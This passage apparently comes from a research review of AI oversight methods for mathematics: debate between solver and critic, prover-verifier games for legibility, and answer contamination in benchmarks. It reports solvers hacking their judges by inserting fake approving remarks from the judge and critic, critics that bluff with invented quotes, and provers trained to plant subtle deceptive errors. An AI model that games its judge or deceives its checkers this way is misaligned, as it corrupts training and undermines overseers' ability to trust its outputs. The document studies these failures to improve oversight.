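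The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could delay reward hacking even without a critic. To check the training dynamics, the researchers tested solvers and critics from nearby points in training against one another. Neither role improved consistently after about 40% of training, when accuracy also levelled off. This suggests that the solver had stabilised and was not just learning slowly, but a baseline with the same low learning rate would be a better test.

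### What the solver and the critic learned

In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The solver also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

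In one problem, a boss adds nine letters in order to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed the eighth letter by lunch, and the solver must count the possible orders for the remaining typing. The solver assumed that the ninth letter was still to come and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. After its argument, the solver added a series of approving remarks attributed to the critic and the judge, ending with "To be REWARDED", and the judge found the reasoning sound.

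Such tricks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, RLVR did much worse on new problems, while the baseline's reward there fell less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the policy could learn a trick from a few problems where it works and then use it everywhere.

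With debate, the solver did not develop the same hacking behaviours, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic earns no reward if its concession persuades the judge. It learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

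Some critiques were valuable because they let the judge reject a wrong answer without solving the problem. In one debate, the solver had to minimize the product of two expressions that add up to 8. It derived a lower bound for one expression and assumed that the expression could equal it. The critic objected that no allowed numbers give that value. The judge rejected the answer without finding the true minimum, since a minimum that no allowed numbers attain must be wrong. Many other flaws would have required the judge to work out the answer itself.

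The critic also attacked correct solutions. It accused one solver of contradicting itself about the rule for geometric sequences, but the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection. The judge could do this because the dispute involved only a few lines of school mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect unsound but persuasive arguments to be much harder to recognize on subjective tasks, so debate may look better on mathematics problems than it would on those tasks.

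### Why the critic needed a word limit

The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized the critic for exceeding it. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against the solver. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although accuracy remained stable.

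The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any possible objection. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also restricts honest criticism, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and the judge may then miss it.

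### Weaker judges and longer debates

To see whether a weaker judge would depend more on the debate, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then hacked the judge sooner. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal by the solver helped more, bringing accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the standard judge, presumably because one critique was enough to keep it reliable.

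The arguments also got worse. The critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotes from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and made accusations against the critic. Software could catch the invented quotes, as in the experiments with hidden stories, but not the other false claims.

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang asked whether the gap between judge and policy matters, or only the judge's own ability. A 3B judge was about six times as large as its 0.5B policy, while a 7B judge was about five times as large as its 1.5B policy. The gap in skill was also wider for the first pair, yet the 0.5B policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. Across the 12 combinations of judge and policy, better judges were harder to fool in the long run, but there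 were too few combinations to separate the two explanations. Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as their policies, so the results provide little evidence about overseeing a stronger model.

### Other attempts to protect the judge

Kenton and colleagues also tried two methods without a critic, and both did worse than the baseline. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions. The policy hacked this judge even faster because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, although seeing a correct solution might have helped it spot a wrong one. In the second, the solver had to write short numbered steps to make its work easier to check. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

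Allowing draws in the debate did not help either. Nor did using a fixed model as the critic instead of training one.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when its reward depended on its own verdict. When its reward depended instead on the frozen judge reaching the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

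Finally, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Accuracy started much lower than with ordinary prompts, but training raised it to about the same peak, both in debate and in the baseline. The solver learned to ignore the instruction because it was easier to win with right answers. Kenton and colleagues admit that this is a mild test, since a tendency acquired in earlier training may be harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt.

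### Accuracy that rises while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on MATH and found a different pattern. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on Level 4 and 5 problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the same model as the debaters in others. The shorter form of debate had a solution and a critique, and the longer form added a rebuttal and a final reply by the critic.

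The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, even without a critic. With the weak judge, debate led to higher accuracy than training without a critic but lower accuracy than training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, which was almost always correct from the start, the methods gave nearly indistinguishable results. Each comparison used a single random seed.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions. It used harsh, emotional language to call almost every solution inadequate, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer debates it often began by agreeing with the solution, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the weak judge's accuracy in these debates fell sharply. The stronger judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

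The solver kept improving under such a judge, which is possible if the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, only 35% of its verdicts are correct, but a right solution still earns 0.15 more reward on average than a wrong one.

Training without a critic encourages the solver to look for false acceptances, so a wrong solution can receive as much reward as a right one. A critic looks for false rejections. These can also seriously harm training if the critic wins nearly every debate, because right and wrong solutions then receive almost the same reward. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the runs by Kenton and colleagues that had no word limit.

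### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Private AIME-like set | MATH, levels 4 and 5 |
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rises, then falls | Rises |
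| Judge with a critic | Stays reliable much longer | Rejects more and more right solutions |

Kenton and colleagues cite saturation, meaning that the Qwen model had little left to learn about solving MATH problems or judging solutions to them. Wells and colleagues also limited the model's reasoning, so some of the rise in accuracy may have come from it learning to solve familiar problems in fewer words.

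Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word. These rules may well encourage spurious critiques, but they can't explain the difference, because Kenton and colleagues' main debate protocol has both features.

The word limit is a more likely explanation, because without one the critic in the study by Kenton and colleagues also came to dominate the judge. The judge's strength probably matters too, since critics easily misled the weakened version of Flash Lite but took longer to mislead the stronger judge in the study by Wells and colleagues. Neither study varied the problems, the judge and the length of critiques separately, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown.

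### Whether the critic has to learn

Training a critic makes debate slower and less stable, which a fixed critic would avoid. The research group Arcadia Alignment (Gould et al., 2026) tested the value of a stronger critic without training any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored each solution-critique pair. Choosing the solution that the judge scored highest out of several imitates training the solver, and choosing the most damaging critique imitates training the critic.

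The study used only 28 questions, ten on programming and the rest on visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On programming and proofs, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, as in reward hacking. Showing the judge a critique reduced this effect. Selecting more damaging critiques had no clear further benefit, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small one.

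This seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a fixed critic was no better than none. But selecting among finished solutions cannot teach a solver a trick that works on every problem. In real training, the solver could learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, and a critic that also learns might catch up. Arcadia Alignment lists this difference among the limits of its method.

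Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, found that trained critics improved factual writing and code more than fixed critics did. In their method, the critic names a likely error and an external validator checks whether it is real, so the critic gets no reward for a false claim. A program could check a disputed calculation in mathematics the same way, but it could not determine whether a research plan overlooks something important.

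## Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

An opponent can warn the judge about a bad solution, but it gives the policy little help in writing solutions that are easy to check. In the debate experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, requiring short numbered steps did not help with this either. Another approach leaves the format open, trains the judge along with the policy, and rewards the policy for correct solutions that the judge can recognize as correct.

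### Legibility

Legibility is how reliably a limited checker can tell from reading a solution whether it is correct. A bare "24" in reply to the question of how many divisors 360 has is correct but not legible. A wrong solution can still be legible. For example, one that lists the divisors in pairs (1 × 360, 2 × 180 and so on) but leaves out 15 × 24 arrives at 22, and a checker who goes through the numbers in order can spot the missing pair.

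A legible solution need not explain how the model reached its answer. The model may have remembered the number 24 from its training data and written the list of pairs afterwards. The list would then misrepresent where the answer came from but still show that the answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* draws this distinction for people who consult chatbots. Since a model's account of its own reasoning may be false, the paper proposes that people check a supporting derivation or the claim's consequences instead.

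Persuasive writing, such as a claim to have double-checked everything, makes a checker more likely to accept a solution whether or not it is correct. A test of legibility therefore has to include wrong solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a model's outputs legible to people if people accept the correct ones and reject wrong ones that look similar.

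### Completeness and soundness

In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak verifier that can carry out simple checks. The verifier is complete if some prover can always get it to accept a true claim, and sound if no prover can get it to accept a false one.

Suppose a prover claims that a number is the product of two smaller ones. For 8,051, the prover can send the factor 83, and the verifier divides and gets 97. For 8,053, which is prime, the verifier will reject any factor the prover proposes. The verifier is complete and sound here even if it could never have found the factors itself.

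Kirchner and colleagues adapt the terms to written solutions. In their version, completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any model of the prover's type could write. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that a model may fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to others. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions.

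Language models cannot meet such standards perfectly, so researchers relax them. Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of that prover's correct solutions but rarely accepts wrong ones from provers with limited training in deception. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also allows the verifier to reject a small share of correct solutions in some settings.

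Even relaxed soundness requires more than a low false acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes, because it also covers tricks that are rare until a prover learns to use them.

When people do the checking, making a review better at rejecting false claims (sounder) can make it worse at accepting true ones (less complete). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses reviews that consist of several small checks and reject a claim if it fails any of them. Suppose the checks are independent and each has a 25% chance of exposing a false claim. A false claim then passes ten checks only 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). But if a true claim has a 5% chance of failing each check, because the model replies badly or the person makes a mistake, it passes all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

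### Why the verifier has to move first

Most claims have no ready-made check like division. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that two neural networks could discover one by training against each other. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that is wrong. The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and for misleading it when the correct answer is no.

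The outcome depends on which network chooses its strategy first. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can exploit anything the messages reveal about the correct answer, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier chooses first, the prover will look for messages that fool the verifier, so the verifier does best with a rule that prevents this. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of the verifier-first game are exactly the complete and sound rules, provided such a rule exists and the verifier chooses before it sees the particular question. If both networks choose at the same time, they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

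In one toy experiment, a verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image while seeing only part of the image. A prover suggested where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover to deceive it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When the researchers optimized the messages directly, it rejected 99%. A verifier that had trained with an always cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims.

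The verifier's handicap in that task was an information gap. On mathematics problems, it would be a capability gap.

### Training a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the game to GSM8K, which they enlarged with 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was usually much smaller than the prover. Each player had its own half of the training problems. A round of training went as follows:

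1. The initial prover and the provers from earlier rounds supply solutions to the verifier's problems. The answer key labels them, and the researchers balance right and wrong ones.
2. The verifier learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. The prover gets problems from its own half, with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the sneaky role, it has to write a plausible solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
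4. Reinforcement learning rewards the prover according to its role, the answer key and the verifier's score.

For the next round, both models return to their initial state, and the latest prover's solutions are added to the verifier's training data. Each new prover therefore faces a verifier trained on the tricks of earlier provers.

The reward uses a relative score, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover is meant to give a right answer in the helpful role and a wrong one in the sneaky role.

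- If the relative score is positive and the answer suits the role, the reward is the relative score.
- If the relative score is positive and the answer does not suit the role, the reward is minus the relative score.
- If the relative score is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the divisor problem, and the verifier gives them an average score of 0.5. In practice, the prover would write a separate batch for each role, but using the same four solutions shows how the rewards differ.

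| Solution | Answer | Score | Relative score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why each exponent allows one more choice than its size, then multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gives the answer without any working | 24 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Neatly multiplies the exponents, 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds the exponents and the prime factors together | 16 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

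Training makes the first solution more likely in the helpful role and the third more likely in the sneaky role. In the helpful role, the bare answer 24 gets a lower reward than the neat argument for 6, although 24 is right. In the theory of Kirchner and colleagues, any answer that suits the role should get a higher reward than any answer that does not. They departed from the theory here because this way of assigning rewards worked better in practice.

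In the next round, the verifier trains on other problems where the sneaky prover did not add 1 to the exponents, and learns to give those solutions low scores. The sneaky prover then needs a less obvious error. It might use the right method but factorize 360 as 2⁴ × 3² × 5, which is 720, and get 30. A verifier can catch this by multiplying out the factorization. The helpful prover can set its solution apart by writing out that multiplication.

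Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, with a fixed penalty for every answer that did not suit the role. The helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors. With the main reward, the small model could tell the solutions apart little better than chance by the last round.

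### The legibility tax

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

To measure legibility, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They balanced right and wrong solutions. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 verdicts. The contractors judged the initial model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions by the model trained for correctness alone. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking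 matters most.

When trained with the game, the helpful prover kept writing coherent solutions, and the contractors judged them faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they were as legible as the initial model's solutions and correct much more often. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness (60% versus 80%, according to Kim and Lee). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

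Final-answer matching may have exaggerated how much legibility the baseline lost. The contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but their judgments were scored by whether the final answer was right, so rejecting an unintelligible solution with the right answer counted as an error.

### Solutions written to deceive people

The contractors in the main study did not see the sneaky prover's solutions. The wrong solutions they judged came from models meant to answer correctly, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can resist deliberate deception.

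In an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, ten contractors had one minute per solution and became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would have improved their accuracy over time, which makes the decline more striking, but fatigue could explain all of it.

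If the decline is real, the sneaky prover had learned to make errors that people also miss. The verifier trained on such errors after each round, while the contractors never found out whether their verdicts were right. The small verifier's ability to reject wrong solutions would then not guarantee that people could reject them too.

The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate provers only to deceive it, and these generally needed more training steps with each round. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps.

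### Verifiers of the wrong size

Kirchner and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used to pretrain it. Training behaved similarly with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced a weak prover with poor legibility. For example, when a problem asked for the age of a girl's father, that prover added up sums of money and answered 385 dollars instead of 45 years.

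A verifier as large as the prover caused a different failure. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. The human verdicts on these solutions also came from the pilot.

The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that better training settings would have helped. If similarity is the problem, the previous generation of a model may be a poor verifier for this kind of training, although Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it a natural judge for the next one.

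### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues note that they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it to the reader. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tested such a division in February 2026, using much smaller models. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to solve problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, with rewards based on the answer key, and kept this solver fixed afterward. A translator based on the same model rewrote its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. The verifier was based on Qwen2-1.5B.

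| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. This was easy because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and a requirement to end with it.

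The reproduction of the original game also showed a large tax, but it differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and parts of the reward. The reproduction's prover had to write a solution directly, whereas the translator started from the solver's complete attempt. Kim and Lee acknowledge that having no room to reason first could be another main cause of the tax. Letting the original kind of prover reason before it writes its solution would test this.

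They did not have people check the translations. They report from samples that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one sample is harder to check than the solution it replaced. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total over two days if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives 168 as the answer, leaving out the addition of 42 and 126 that was in the solver's original text. The sneaky translator takes almost the same steps and gives 126. To choose between them, a reader has to return to the question and supply the missing step.

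### Conflicting measurements of newer models

The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues covered one family of models and one set of problems. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 open models without training them. They gave a weak model the beginning of a stronger model's correct reasoning, cut off at many points, and recorded how often the weak model reached the right answer. They call the average success rate "transfer utility".

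Across MATH, GPQA and logic questions from a law school admission test, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so accurate models need not be hard to follow. The models differ in many ways besides their training for correctness, so the comparison is only weak evidence that such training makes solutions harder to follow.

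Helping a reader finish a solution is also different from helping the reader find an error, so Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge complete reasoning. On MATH, the judge Phi-3-Mini did better on reasoning by models with high transfer utility. The rank correlation between transfer utility and the judge's F1 score was 0.85 for errors the researchers planted and 0.81 for the models' own errors. On GPQA, they found no such benefit after accounting for the length of the reasoning. They think this is because a small model can recheck algebra but cannot work out scientific facts it lacks. Legible writing may therefore help a weak checker more in mathematics than in subjects that depend on specialist knowledge.

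Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use "legible" differently in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They call reasoning legible if a person can follow it, even if it is confused or wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning behind five models' correct answers to difficult questions. The legibility scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7%, although it ranked second to last for transfer utility.

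Part of the difference is that reasoning can be easy to read while leaving out a step that a weaker reader needs. Emmons and colleagues measure such omissions separately, as "coverage", but GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.7% on that too. Their grader was a strong model, which may overlook gaps that it can easily fill. Because they graded only reasoning that led to right answers, their scores don't measure how often a reader would accept a wrong answer.

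*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish legibility scores based on how easily people can follow a model's reasoning, with separate scores for whether the reasoning matches what the model computed and for how often harmful behaviour escapes a monitor. It also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. Such a model could still write a legible proof for a checker, but the proof would not show how the model reached the answer or what it intended.

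### What the game needs from mathematics

The answer key determines how the verifier's training examples are labeled and which solutions suit each prover's role. If the key wrongly gave 6 as the number of divisors of 360, the helpful prover would be rewarded for a convincing argument for 6, and the sneaky prover for a correct solution. A similar error in the verifier's training problems would teach it to prefer the wrong argument. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are very difficult or expensive to obtain. They hope legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other subjects, but did not test this.

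For harder mathematics, the verifier could be trained on other kinds of labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one on scores for whole proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the Lean proof checker to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. Its verifier did better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K on four of five test sets, including Hard2Verify, where it led by 9.7 percentage points.

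But the researchers also need to check whether each new solution suits the prover's role. For proofs, they would need a reliable grader throughout training, and if the grader were another model, the prover could learn to exploit it too.

The short problems also made the human checkers' work easier. A contractor could often read the whole solution within 45 seconds, and it took no special knowledge to detect many of the errors. For example, one sneaky solution gave the time from November 1 to February 28 as 14 days.

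The contractors, unlike an overseer of superhuman work, could have solved the problems themselves with more time. The small verifiers were less capable than their provers, but training failed when the gap was largest. If people were as far behind a future system as the smallest verifier was behind its prover, the same training might not produce solutions they could check.

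## Answers the models have already seen

An answer key can test a judge only if the judge does not already know the answers. Experimenters leave the key out of the judge's prompt, but the model's training data may have included the problems or their answers, which is called contamination. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people quickly copy new problem sets into repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data. The effect on an oversight experiment depends on which of the models has memorized the answers.

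### A judge, a policy or a debater that remembers

A judge that has memorized that 360 has 24 divisors can grade a solution by checking only its last line. Final-answer matching gives this judge full marks. On a new problem, the judge would have to check the reasoning, and its score on the memorized problem is no evidence that it can.

If the model has memorized the answers, easy-to-hard transfer looks stronger than it is. Suppose a model solves only 20% of the hard test problems before the experiment, partly because it often gives its answer in the wrong format. Training on easy problems teaches it the format, so it can output the memorized answers, and its accuracy rises to 60%. Training on hard problems raises it to 62%. Easy training therefore recovers (60 − 20) ÷ (62 − 20), or 95%, of the supervision gap. On hard problems that the model has never seen, easy training might raise accuracy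 from 20% to only 25% and hard training to 40%, so easy training would recover only 25% of the gap.

Hase and colleagues, who introduced this ratio, could not rule out such recall in their results. Accuracy fell as the questions got harder, so their models cannot have memorized every answer, but they may have memorized some. Hase and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on private questions or on questions collected after the models' training data.

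Debaters that have memorized the answer can identify the correct side before the debate starts. One can build an argument towards the correct answer, 24, and a critic can confidently attack a solution that gives 6 without having found the mistake. On a new question, the debaters would have to work out the answer themselves, and both could be wrong.

### What the judge's score without help can reveal

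The usual control is to have the judge answer alone. A remembered answer helps the judge about as much without a debate as with one, so this control measures the judge's own recall but not the debaters'.

Suppose the debaters saw 100 of 200 problems in training, while the judge saw none of them:

| | Seen by the debaters | New to all models | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, correct | 60 | 60 | 120 (60%) |
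| Judge after debate, correct | 90 | 66 | 156 (78%) |
| Gain in percentage points | 30 | 6 | 18 |

The experimenter would report a gain of 18 points, although debate adds only 6 on new problems. The experimenter could not detect this from the judge's score alone, since it is 60% on both halves.

If the judge had also seen the first 100 problems, it might get 95 of them right alone and 97 after a debate. Its total would then rise from 155 to 163, a gain of only 4 percentage points, so debate would look less useful than it is. Contamination can therefore bias the result in either direction.

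When experimenters pair an older judge with newer debaters to create a capability gap, the debaters are quite likely to have seen answers that the judge has not. A contest held between the two models' training cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end) is new to the judge but may be familiar to the debaters.

### New problems in the style of GSM8K

A model that relies on skill alone should do about as well on new problems as on old ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this at the company Scale AI in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate GSM8K, without help from language models.

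The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also each scored about the same on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models had a gap. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorization was one cause among several.

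The strongest models of 2024 showed almost no gap. They may also have seen the problems but been able to solve them anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

Even the affected models could reason. Phi-2 still solved over half of the new problems, though it scored 6% lower on them. Memory is therefore unlikely to account for most of a judge's performance on GSM8K. But it could still distort scores by several points, which is more than many of the differences between oversight methods. Judges are also often small models, which showed these gaps more often.

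### Altered MATH problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 Level 5 problems from MATH in two ways. A simple change, such as a different number, leaves the solution method intact. A hard change also alters only a few words, but the original method no longer works. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model that recites the old answer will be wrong.

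| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B's results illustrate memorization. After a simple change to the problems, its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on those from the training part of MATH, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test part. Developers may legitimately train on the training part, but an experimenter who took oversight problems from it would largely be measuring this model's memory.

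The drops after hard changes are more difficult to interpret because these changes also make the problems harder, so individual errors are more revealing. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version right in half of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes came from treating it as the original problem. A judge that made the same mistake would accept 1/12 and reject 1/36.

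### Problems completed from memory

A more direct test is to cut off a problem partway through and see whether the model can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the remaining text exactly:

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
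| AMC (an easier contest than AIME) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B was given a shorter excerpt, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

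Skill cannot explain these results, because a model needs the whole question to solve a problem. The drop to zero on later problems also makes lucky guessing unlikely. But a model that fails the test can still be contaminated, since it may have memorized an answer or a method without the exact wording.

Qwen models are common in oversight research. Test-time reinforcement learning produced one of its largest gains on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination with the most exact completions here. Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in the Qwen3 series, which includes the model that Wells and colleagues trained on MATH.

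Comparing scores on old and new contests gives weaker evidence. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found that many models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than their results on newer contests would predict. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with a July 2024 cutoff scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. When its reasoning did not reach a conclusion, it was right on 6.6% of the old problems and none of the new ones. The paper attributes this difference to memory. However, only 19 new problems are in that group, and a model with a 6.6% success rate would miss all 19 about a quarter of the time.

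### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards from the answer key. An early version of the paper reported a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding wrong answers. The same methods often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

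If a judge had produced those random rewards, its verdicts would have seemed almost as useful as the answer key. If training on a real judge's verdicts raises this model's accuracy by 24 points, the verdicts may account for fewer than three of those points. An experimenter can check this by also training the model on random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a detail of GRPO, the training method. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches a limit, typically 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% reaches the limit at 60%, but a token at 85% never does, because 1.2 times 85% is more than 100%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In this case, the model often reasoned by writing computer code without running it, and the share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90%.

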